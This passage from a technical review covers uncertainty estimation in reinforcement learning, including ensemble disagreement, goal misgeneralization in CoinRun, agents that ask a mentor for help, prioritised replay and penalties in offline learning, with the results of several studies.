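The group had also tried using an ensemble to prevent mistakes directly. In a simple grid world with lava, averaging the Q-values of nine networks reduced the number of catastrophes, because one network's mistakenly high value for a fatal move had less influence. A separate classifier that blocked any action with a predicted chance of catastrophe above 50% also helped. In CoinRun, averaging made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that an ensemble's choices are less consistent from one step to the next, which matters when a jump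 depends on momentum.

### An agent with the wrong goal

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Agents trained on it tend to learn to run right. If the coin is somewhere else, they jump over it and keep going. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help from a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, it took the helper's action instead of its own. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

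The agent's network gives every action a probability, and the researchers derived five uncertainty measures from its outputs. The agent is uncertain by one of these measures if even its most probable action has a low probability. The researchers chose the thresholds from values recorded in ordinary levels, which let them adjust the share of steps in which the agent asked to about 5%, 20% or any other value.

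With all five measures, the agent collected the coin more often than it did without help, and no measure was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help near the coin. It mostly asked after it had mistakenly passed the coin, at the wall on the far right, where the coin had been in training.

Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the helper earlier, before the agent had passed the coin. Without this comparison, the uncertainty measures would have seemed responsible for the agent's success, when most of it was due to the helper. The driving studies that lacked a random alarm therefore don't show whether uncertainty was better than chance at timing alarms.

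The researchers also tried a detector that measures how far an observation lies from those in training. It did barely better than the five probability measures when given the raw image. When given the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests were unrelated to the appearance of the coin.

To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two more networks on the test levels themselves to time the requests. Both did far better than random timing. The network that received the image triggered requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the agent's internal features triggered requests in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. This suggests that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no uncertainty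 measure that uses only those features can detect that the coin has moved.

### Why a whole ensemble can share the mistake

Trinh and colleagues tested a single agent. An ensemble would do better only if some of its members had learned to go to the coin. In the ordinary levels, going to the coin and going to the wall are the same thing, so the data cannot determine which goal is right. Ideally, the members would split between the two goals, but they may all prefer the same one because they learn in the same way.

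A model with two weights can illustrate this. Let *c* be the agent's closeness to the coin and *w* its closeness to the wall, and suppose that the true value of a state is *c*. The coin takes up only a few pixels, so let the input for the wall be ten times as strong. Each member predicts

$$Q = a \cdot 10w + b \cdot c$$

In training, *w* and *c* are always equal, and a member fits the data perfectly whenever 10*a* + *b* = 1. Each update changes *a* ten times as much as *b*, because the gradient is proportional to the input. A member that starts with weights near zero therefore ends up with *a* = 10/101 and *b* = 1/101, and 99% of its prediction comes from the wall.

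If the coin moves so that *w* and *c* differ by 0.5, the prediction is wrong by about 0.5. If the members' starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the spread of their predictions is only 0.005, a hundredth of the error.

Randomized prior functions would increase the spread by making the members differ more at the start. For the spread to match the error in this model, the starting weights would need a standard deviation of 1. The members' first predictions would then vary by about ten times the value they have to learn. Bootstrap resampling would not help, because the coin is on the right in every sample.

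The theory of wide networks gives a similar result. An image with a moved coin differs from a training image in only a few pixels. If their similarity is 0.99, about 2% of the starting variance remains for the new image. Real networks might agree less on the wrong goal, and an experiment with an ensemble on Trinh and colleagues' levels could measure how much less.

### Several good actions

Ensemble members can also disagree when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a goal diagonally up and to the right. Moving up and moving right are equally good, so well-trained agents may choose differently. Eilers, Burton and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, developed a way to remove such false alarms.

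Their method uses only the actions that the members choose, so it also works if the Q-values are inaccessible. It counts the votes for each action and computes the variance of the counts. A high variance means that the members agree. With ten members and four actions, the possibilities include:

| Votes for the four actions | Variance of the counts |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
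| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 |

An even split between two good moves looks much more uncertain than a unanimous vote. To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues replace the unknown obstacle with a known one in the same place, then subtract the variance of the vote counts in the actual scene from the variance in this familiar version. If the votes split 5 to 5 in both versions, the difference is zero and the method raises no alarm. If the vote is unanimous near the known obstacle but splits 3, 3, 2, 2 near the unknown one, the difference is 18.5.

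They trained the agents for a million steps each on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with ten randomly placed obstacles. The test scene had a line of known obstacles and one obstacle of an unknown kind. For every position of the agent and the unknown obstacle, they calculated the probability of a missed hazard and of a false alarm:

| Method | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 4.16% | none |
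| Votes only | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Votes with the correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The correction caught more than a third of the hazards that voting alone had missed, with slightly fewer false alarms. But voting alone accounted for most of the improvement over an agent with no alarm. The calculation assumes that the agent always avoids the obstacle after a warning.

A bigger difficulty is that the correction requires knowing which object is unfamiliar in order to replace it. The researchers knew this on the grid because they had put the object there themselves, but in traffic, identifying what is unusual about a scene is a large part of the problem. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable familiar scene to future work.

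Comparing Q-values instead of votes avoids many of these false alarms, because networks that vote for different actions can still give those actions nearly the same value. But Q-values can also differ widely between networks without affecting the decision. The table gives three invented cases in which two networks estimate the values of "go" and "give way". The agent takes the action with the higher average value. The last column shows how far the chosen action's value is below each network's highest value, averaged over the two networks.

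| Case | Network A | Network B | Same vote? | Spread for the chosen action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good actions | 0.70 and 0.69 | 0.69 and 0.70 | No | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Clear choice | −0.2 and 0.7 | −0.8 and 0.3 | Yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Risky choice | 0.9 and 0.2 | −0.3 and 0.2 | No | 0.6 | 0.25 |

An alarm based on votes would go off needlessly for the equally good actions, and a sensitive alarm based on spread would go off needlessly for the clear choice. The expected loss is large only for the risky choice, so it may be better for flagging decisions. The expected loss would still be zero for a mistake that all the networks share.

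### Choosing which tasks to refuse

In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger and colleagues tested whether an agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, even in scenes that resembled its training data. The agent has to open the door of a given colour in a room with four doors of different colours. Each time it succeeds, it gets a reward and continues from another random position until the episode ends.

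The agent learns only from recordings of another policy. That policy is an expert at most tasks but always fails at certain ones, such as opening doors on the north wall. Trying to improve on these failures leads the agent to actions that the recordings do not cover, so its Q-values for those actions are guesses.

At the start of an episode, the agent can reject some door colours, and it must then open a door of one of the remaining colours. Most combinations of rooms and tasks occur in the recordings, so the novelty of the starting scene is a poor predictor of which tasks will fail. The table lists the average return for the smallest and largest rooms.

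| How the agent picks tasks to reject | Maximum size 5 | Maximum size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation, standard form | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Zanger and colleagues' single network | 10.54 | 6.72 |

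The standard form of random network distillation did worse than random rejection in rooms of every size, so it must have tended to reject tasks that the agent could do. Ensembles with randomized prior functions did much better. An ensemble of three networks clearly beat random rejection, and the score rose further with 15 and 35. All the scores are for the best policy at any point in training, so an engineer who has to choose a policy without such a test should expect somewhat lower scores.

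This is good evidence that disagreement between value networks can predict failures in scenes that look familiar. But these failures happen because the agent plans an action for which it has no data, and the networks' estimates for that action differ. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, fails while running to the right, as it has always done. A method that works well for untried actions may therefore be useless for detecting a wrong goal.

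### Learning to choose the safe action

An agent can act on its uncertainty without a fixed threshold by choosing the action that does best under the most pessimistic of its networks. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested this idea on a simple task with handwritten digits. The agent sees an image and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which is like asking for help, always earns 0.25.

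After training on digits, the agent had to respond to pictures of clothing and letters. An agent with a single reward network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing images. Otherwise it chose the digit with the highest predicted reward, no matter how little the picture looked like a digit.

The cautious agent draws *N* networks from an ensemble, finds the *k* that predict the lowest reward for its current policy, and improves the policy for those. It repeats this 100 times. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, each repetition improves the policy for the one network of twenty that predicts the lowest reward. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran this for each image separately, the agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters, but only 2% of new digits. Its accuracy on digits remained at least 96%.

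The agent was not told that the eleventh action was safe. All its networks learned that this action earns 0.25 whatever the image, so their predictions for it agreed even for a picture of a boot. Their predictions for the digit actions differed, and the lowest were often below 0.25. The method therefore depends on an action whose reward is reliable even in unfamiliar situations. Braking at the intersection is usually such an action, but not if another car is close behind.

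When the agent planned for all the images together, it asked for help much less often, with 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters. In this version, the worst network is the one with the lowest average estimate over all images. A network can give a low estimate for one boot and a high one for the next, so averaging cancels out much of the disagreement about each image. An alarm that averages uncertainty over a whole drive could lose information in the same way.

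The letters that the agent treated as digits included *o*, *s* and *z*, which look like 0, 5 and 2. The networks had all learned the same digits and apparently extended them to these letters in the same way. Caution based on disagreement can't help when the networks make the same mistake, just as it can't when they share a wrong goal. The method also took a lot of computation, since the researchers trained 2,000 networks for a single-step task.

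### What asking for help can guarantee

An agent that learns only by trial and error can't reliably avoid irreversible mistakes. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to disaster, it has to try one to find out which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

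Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe if the agent takes action *a* in state *x*, and let π(*x*) be the mentor's action there. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The difference on the left is the change in safety from following the mentor's advice for *x*′ in state *x*. It is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two states.

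This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for advice in an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice for one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, and the agent asks for advice in 1,000 of them. In the rest it guesses, and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over a million steps the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

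A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. At each step it picks a policy according to these weights and measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose the action this policy proposes. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks for help.

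Learning from the mentor limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the harm from each one to *L* times the threshold. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of steps in which it asks for help. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, it gives little protection if the mentor is unsafe.

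Unlike ensemble disagreement, the distance test uses the mentor's decisions as well as the states. If the agent proposes "go" in a state where the mentor has always chosen "give way", the nearest recorded "go" may be far enough away that the agent asks for help, even though the state is familiar. The test can therefore catch some bad decisions in familiar states that a detector that uses only the state would miss.

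Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent never returns to a starting state, and the number of possible states can be infinite. With *T* steps and states described by *n* numbers, the reward it loses compared with the mentor and the number of times it asks both grow no faster than

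$$T^{\,\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to logarithmic and constant factors. The share of steps with a request then shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), which is very slow if *n* is large. For the ten variables of the intersection scene, and with all other factors set to 1, the agent would ask in about half of its first three million steps. The share would reach 10% only after 10<sup>22</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could improve this considerably, because their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor.

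The guarantee also requires a distance measure that reflects which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 and 3.1 millimetres normally mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a suitable description of the image would have to place the two spots far apart. They compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which remains an open problem. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in the middle would have to be far from the training levels, but it would not be if the distances were based on features that leave out the coin.

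## Training studies: finding and filling gaps in the data

Hoel and colleagues suggested using disagreement to find edge cases in the training data, as well as to warn about individual decisions. Engineers could then add similar examples and retrain the agent.

### Searching the stored experiences

A search like this needs a complete log of training because the replay buffer discards old experiences. In the intersection example, each network's buffer holds only the last million of three million steps. After training, the engineer freezes the ten networks, computes their Q-values for every logged state and action, and ranks the experiences by the standard deviation of the ten values. The coefficient of variation would be a poor score here because it also rises when the average Q-value is close to zero.

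The top of the list will contain many near-duplicates, since uncertainty about one moment passes back to the seconds before it. It makes sense to keep only the highest-scoring moment of each episode, and to watch the seconds that follow it as well. The engineer then has to work out why the networks disagree:

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low pseudo-count in the whole log | Collect or simulate more examples |
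| Noisy | High pseudo-count, but similar scenes end differently | Average over more outcomes, or accept the risk |
| Faulty | Impossible record, such as a car that jumps 50 metres | Repair or delete the record |
| Forgotten | High pseudo-count early in training, low later | Replay the old experiences |

Suppose the log has 2,000 near-collisions from the first half million steps and three from the last half million. The agent has had plenty of examples, so the problem is probably forgetting, and collecting new data would waste money.

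Some edge cases won't be near the top of the list because the networks agree on a wrong value. A second list, ranked by the gap between the average prediction and the learning target, could catch some of them.

### A test with planted cases

None of the driving, benchmark and failure-prediction studies, including the one by Hoel and colleagues, tested this search on known rare cases. This would be fairly easy to do in a simulator. Researchers could plant ten kinds of rare event in the intersection task, each in 15 of the 75,000 training episodes. They could also add the other three causes: common drivers who behave at random, corrupted speed readings, and an event that stops occurring after the first tenth of training.

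They would then train the ensemble as usual and count the planted rare episodes among the 100 highest-ranked. A random selection of 100 episodes would contain 0.2 of them on average, so finding 20 would be a hundred times better than chance. The fairest comparison is with a ranking by pseudo-count, which needs no ensemble and might find rare events just as well.

The agent may handle a rare event perfectly, so rarity alone doesn't make an edge case. The researchers should therefore restart the simulator from each flagged moment, try every action several times, and check whether the agent chose badly. An ensemble is worth its extra computation if it finds more of these bad decisions than the pseudo-count does.

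### Why large prediction errors often mean noise

The closest existing work uses uncertainty to choose experiences for replay, which is also a way of ranking stored data. Prioritised replay normally ranks experiences by their temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. If *T* is the target and *Q* the estimate, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-Q)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[T]-Q\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(T)$$

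Training can remove the error in a network's estimate, but not the noise in its target. Suppose a noisy experience has a target of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network correctly estimates 0. The error always has size 1. A predictable experience with a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2 has an error of 0.3. If the agent samples experiences in proportion to their error, it replays the noisy one more than three times as often, although it has nothing left to learn from it.

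Carrasco-Davis and colleagues replace this error with a score that takes both kinds of uncertainty into account. They start from the average squared distance between the target and all the quantiles that the ensemble predicts, and split it into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,i}\big[(T-y_i)^2\big] = \underbrace{(T-\bar y)^2}_{\text{distance to target}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

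Here *ȳ* is the average of all predictions, and the last two terms are the split by Clements and colleagues. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty, *E*, as the sum of the first two terms, so errors shared by all the networks also raise *E*.

The priority of an experience is its *information gain*, the amount by which one more observation should reduce uncertainty. For a Gaussian belief with variance *E* and an observation with noise variance *A*, the variance after the observation is *EA*/(*E* + *A*). The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so it falls by

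$$\tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

The two invented cases from the start illustrate this. The average prediction was 0.2 in both. The speeding driver had a disagreement of 0.10 and an aleatoric part of 0.16, while the blocked view had no disagreement and an aleatoric part of 0.36. Suppose the target is −1 for the speeding driver and 0.8, one of the two predicted outcomes, for the blocked view.

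| | Speeding driver | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Distance to target | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Epistemic uncertainty with this distance | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| Information gain | 1.18 | 0.35 |

The old rule gives the speeding driver twice the priority of the blocked view, and the new rule raises this to 3.4 times. If information gain were calculated from disagreement alone, the speeding driver's would be only 0.24, because the networks' predictions are much further from the target than from each other.

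The blocked view has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.36 in this table even though the networks have learned it perfectly. The new measure of epistemic uncertainty includes noise because it uses the distance to a single sampled target, which is itself noisy. Dividing by the aleatoric part compensates for this, because the ratio is about 1 for any fully learned experience, however noisy. The noise in the measure may be one reason why ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone worked poorly in practice. The paper's explanation is that a large uncertainty can be hard to reduce if the data is noisy.

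Errors that training cannot remove also distort the priorities. If two experiences have reducible uncertainties of 1 and 0.1, the first should get ten times the priority of the second in a simple proportional scheme. If the network cannot fit either experience exactly and this adds 1 to both values, the ratio drops to less than two.

### Slot machines, a maze and 57 games

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tested their method on five slot machines. All had an average reward of 2, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. The buffer held one experience per machine. Ranking by temporal-difference error led the agent to replay the noisiest machine too often and left larger errors in the estimated averages. Ranking by information gain did about as well as ranking by the true distance from the correct average, which an agent normally can't know.

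Ranking by inverse visit count came in between. It draws all the machines about equally often, even though noisy machines take longer to learn. When the machines' averages ranged from 2 to 3, adding the distance to the target generally gave smaller errors than using disagreement alone.

The second test was a small maze, with random rewards near the start and a larger, reliable reward at the end. Uniform replay mostly drew experiences from the early part of the route, and ranking by temporal-difference error concentrated on the random rewards. The new method drew more from the later part and learned fastest. However, it measured epistemic uncertainty by inverse visit count here, so the maze did not test ensemble disagreement.

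For the Atari-57 benchmark of video games, the agent had ten sets of outputs on one shared network. Throughout training, its median score relative to human players was higher than with ordinary prioritised replay or a single network that predicts quantiles. Its gains were very large in some games, such as Asterix and Chopper Command, and its losses in others, such as Breakout and Krull, were smaller. Because the outputs shared most of the network, training took only slightly longer than for a single quantile network (162 hours compared with 149).

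An ensemble can improve scores by itself, so the researchers also trained the same ensemble with four replay rules. Information gain did better than temporal-difference error, epistemic uncertainty alone, and uniform replay. This is good evidence that the ranking rule matters. The size of the advantage is less certain, because each result averages only three training runs and the researchers tuned their own method's settings on five of the games, including Asterix and Chopper Command.

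In a smaller test with a different kind of distributional network, the method was better than temporal-difference error on four of five games and similar on the fifth. The researchers had chosen games in which ordinary prioritised replay was known to work badly.

### More updates or more data?

The slot-machine test seems to support the sparse-update explanation. When the agent ranked experiences by temporal-difference error, it updated the steadiest machine less often, and disagreement and distance to the target stayed higher for that machine. But each time the agent drew a machine from the buffer, it replaced the stored reward with a new one, so a machine with fewer updates had also supplied less data.

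The other two tests don't separate the causes either. The maze test used visit counts, and the Atari results are game scores rather than measurements of disagreement. Changing the replay rule also changes how the agent plays, and therefore what data it collects.

To separate updates from data, one could take a trained agent, stop collecting experiences, and continue training with the flagged ones drawn ten times as often. The researchers would measure disagreement on these experiences and on similar ones that they had kept out of training:

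- If disagreement falls on both, the agent had made too little use of its data, as Hoel and colleagues propose.
- If it falls only on the replayed experiences, the networks have memorised them, and the agent needs more examples.
- If it falls on neither, noise or uncertainty about later states is a more likely cause.

A fall in disagreement would not be enough, because networks can come to agree on a wrong value. The true error should also fall, as it did in the rare region of Saxena and Scheinker's map.

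### Exploring where uncertainty is high

An agent that lacks data can sometimes collect it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tested whether this also helps in situations the agent has never encountered, in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They began with a 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a goal in another. For the test, they moved the start to a third corner.

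One agent explored by taking occasional random actions, while the other added a bonus to actions it had seldom tried. Both learned the best route from the usual start, but only the second reliably found the best route from a new start. The first had rarely visited the cells away from its usual route because it didn't need them during training.

For larger problems, the researchers replaced the visit count with the epistemic part of an ensemble's variance, using the formula of Clements and colleagues. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of value and a bonus proportional to the epistemic standard deviation. Several copies of the agent collect data at once with bonuses of different sizes, partly to guard against forgetting.

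Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of games, including CoinRun, with computer-generated levels. On levels from the full range, its median score was almost three times that of the same kind of quantile network without these additions. In Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, it scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the agent it was based on.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty was essential. On Procgen, two methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than an ordinary deep Q-network. An agent in these games can't tell which level it is in, so the same picture can lead to different returns however often the agent sees it. An engineer who searches a driving log by total uncertainty could similarly get a long list of scenes where the view is blocked.

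These game scores suggest that it is useful to collect data where epistemic uncertainty is high, but they don't establish that the most uncertain states were the rarest.

In a simulator, an engineer can also add more speeding drivers to the training episodes, but this can make the agent too cautious. Suppose that crossing at a blocked view is worth 0.9 if the hidden car is driving normally and −1 if it is speeding. With one speeding driver in 5,000, the average value is 0.90. If half of the training episodes have one, the average drops to −0.05, and the agent learns never to cross. Giving the extra episodes less weight corrects the average but also reduces their effect on training.

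### Asking an expert during training

An agent may reach an uncertain state and still learn little because it crashes immediately. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lets an expert take over in such states, so that the buffer also contains examples of good driving. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the car uses a camera and a laser scanner to cross intersections without traffic lights. The expert is the simulator's rule-based driver, which knows the exact position of every vehicle.

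The agent asks for help when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is unusually high compared with recent values. This comparison adjusts for changes in the normal level of uncertainty during training. However, once uncertainty has settled, the agent keeps asking at about the same rate, no matter how competent it has become. A limit on total advice and a waiting period after each expert takeover keep the agent from relying too much on the expert.

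The table gives the share of successful crossings at intersections that were not part of training:

| Advice during training | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, for up to half of training | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time, for up to half of training | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time, for up to three quarters of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |

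Single-step advice made no clear difference, although the same uncertainty measures triggered it. Five consecutive steps of advice let the agent see a whole manoeuvre. The agent did worse with too much advice than with none.

The best setting raised success by five to seven percentage points, but results varied by about five points between runs, and the researchers picked this setting from more than a dozen. They also didn't test giving advice at random moments, so the gain may come from the expert's driving and not from the timing of the advice. In CoinRun, most of the gain came from the expert's actions.

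### When the data is fixed

Engineers who have only recorded data, for example from hospitals, can't collect more to fill the gaps. Instead, they usually keep the agent away from the gaps by lowering the estimated value of uncertain actions. One common method trains *K* networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in the learning target. A larger *K* gives a larger penalty. If the estimates have a Gaussian distribution, the lowest of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.5.

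Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied this number on recordings of a simulated walking robot. A score of 100 matches an expert. The penalties follow from the Gaussian formula in the paper:

| Networks | Penalty (standard deviations) | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 300 billion |
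| 5 | 1.2 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

With two networks, the penalty was too weak to stop the values from growing without limit. With 15, the penalty was only slightly stronger than with ten, but the values collapsed. Small differences in the penalty add up because each target becomes part of the targets for earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at every step lowers the value by about 100.

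The best number of networks probably doesn't carry over to other ensembles. These networks share most of their weights to save computation, and they all learn from the same target, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues got good results with 64 networks that had separate targets. Nguyen and colleagues also searched for a suitable number between 2 and 20, which is difficult for an engineer who can't try out the resulting policies.

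A penalty based on disagreement can also penalize the wrong actions. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) object, citing earlier work, that ensembles often fail to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For outcomes with a variance of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the noise floor is a standard deviation of about 0.23. With ten networks, the penalty could therefore lower a noisy action's estimated value by about 0.36, even after a million examples.

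Chenreddy and Delage's own experiments address a different weakness, which is that taking the lowest estimate for each action separately can value a policy below every network's estimate. Suppose one network values two actions at 1.0 and 0.2, and another at 0.2 and 1.0. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 0.6 according to both networks, but taking the lowest estimate for each action gives 0.2. They instead look for the worst plausible combination of values, for example within an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the networks' predictions.

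| Recorded steps in LunarLander | Lowest estimate per action | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 |

The scores are percentages of a reference policy's return. The better description of uncertainty helped most when data was scarce. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, it raised the score only from 76 to 79 with 1,000 steps.

More recordings don't always fill a gap. If a cautious operator always replaces a machine early, even a huge dataset has no examples of what happens when an old machine keeps running. Chenreddy and Delage recorded data from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies to study this problem. But the policies took a random action 10% of the time, so larger datasets gradually covered the actions the policies would otherwise have avoided.

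The opposite error is to miss an action that the data doesn't cover. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a simple task in which an agent moves along a line towards a target. They trained several networks to predict the next position and mapped how much the networks disagreed across all positions and step sizes. The networks often agreed about combinations of position and step size that were missing from the data. The maps show this clearly, but the comparison doesn't include a detection rate.

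Wang and colleagues attribute this to confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty, but there may be a simpler reason. If the next position is the current position plus the step, networks can learn this rule from a few examples and apply it correctly everywhere. Their predictions would then agree because they are all correct, even for steps that are not in the data.

Their alternative directly measures how unusual an action is. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from data, to restore a distorted version of the action. The model restores actions like those in the recordings well and other actions badly. The method penalises an unusual action only if it seems to lead to an unfamiliar state or to a worse state than the best familiar action would. Other unusual actions get a bonus.

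The method averaged 93.2 on nine standard datasets of simulated robots, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0. A version that penalised all unusual actions equally still averaged 91.6, so most of the performance doesn't depend on telling good unusual actions from bad ones.

The threshold for "unusual" is a percentile of the errors on the recordings, so some recorded actions always exceed it. Wang and colleagues use the threshold only to train the policy, but an engineer could also inspect the recorded actions above it for rare cases and faults.
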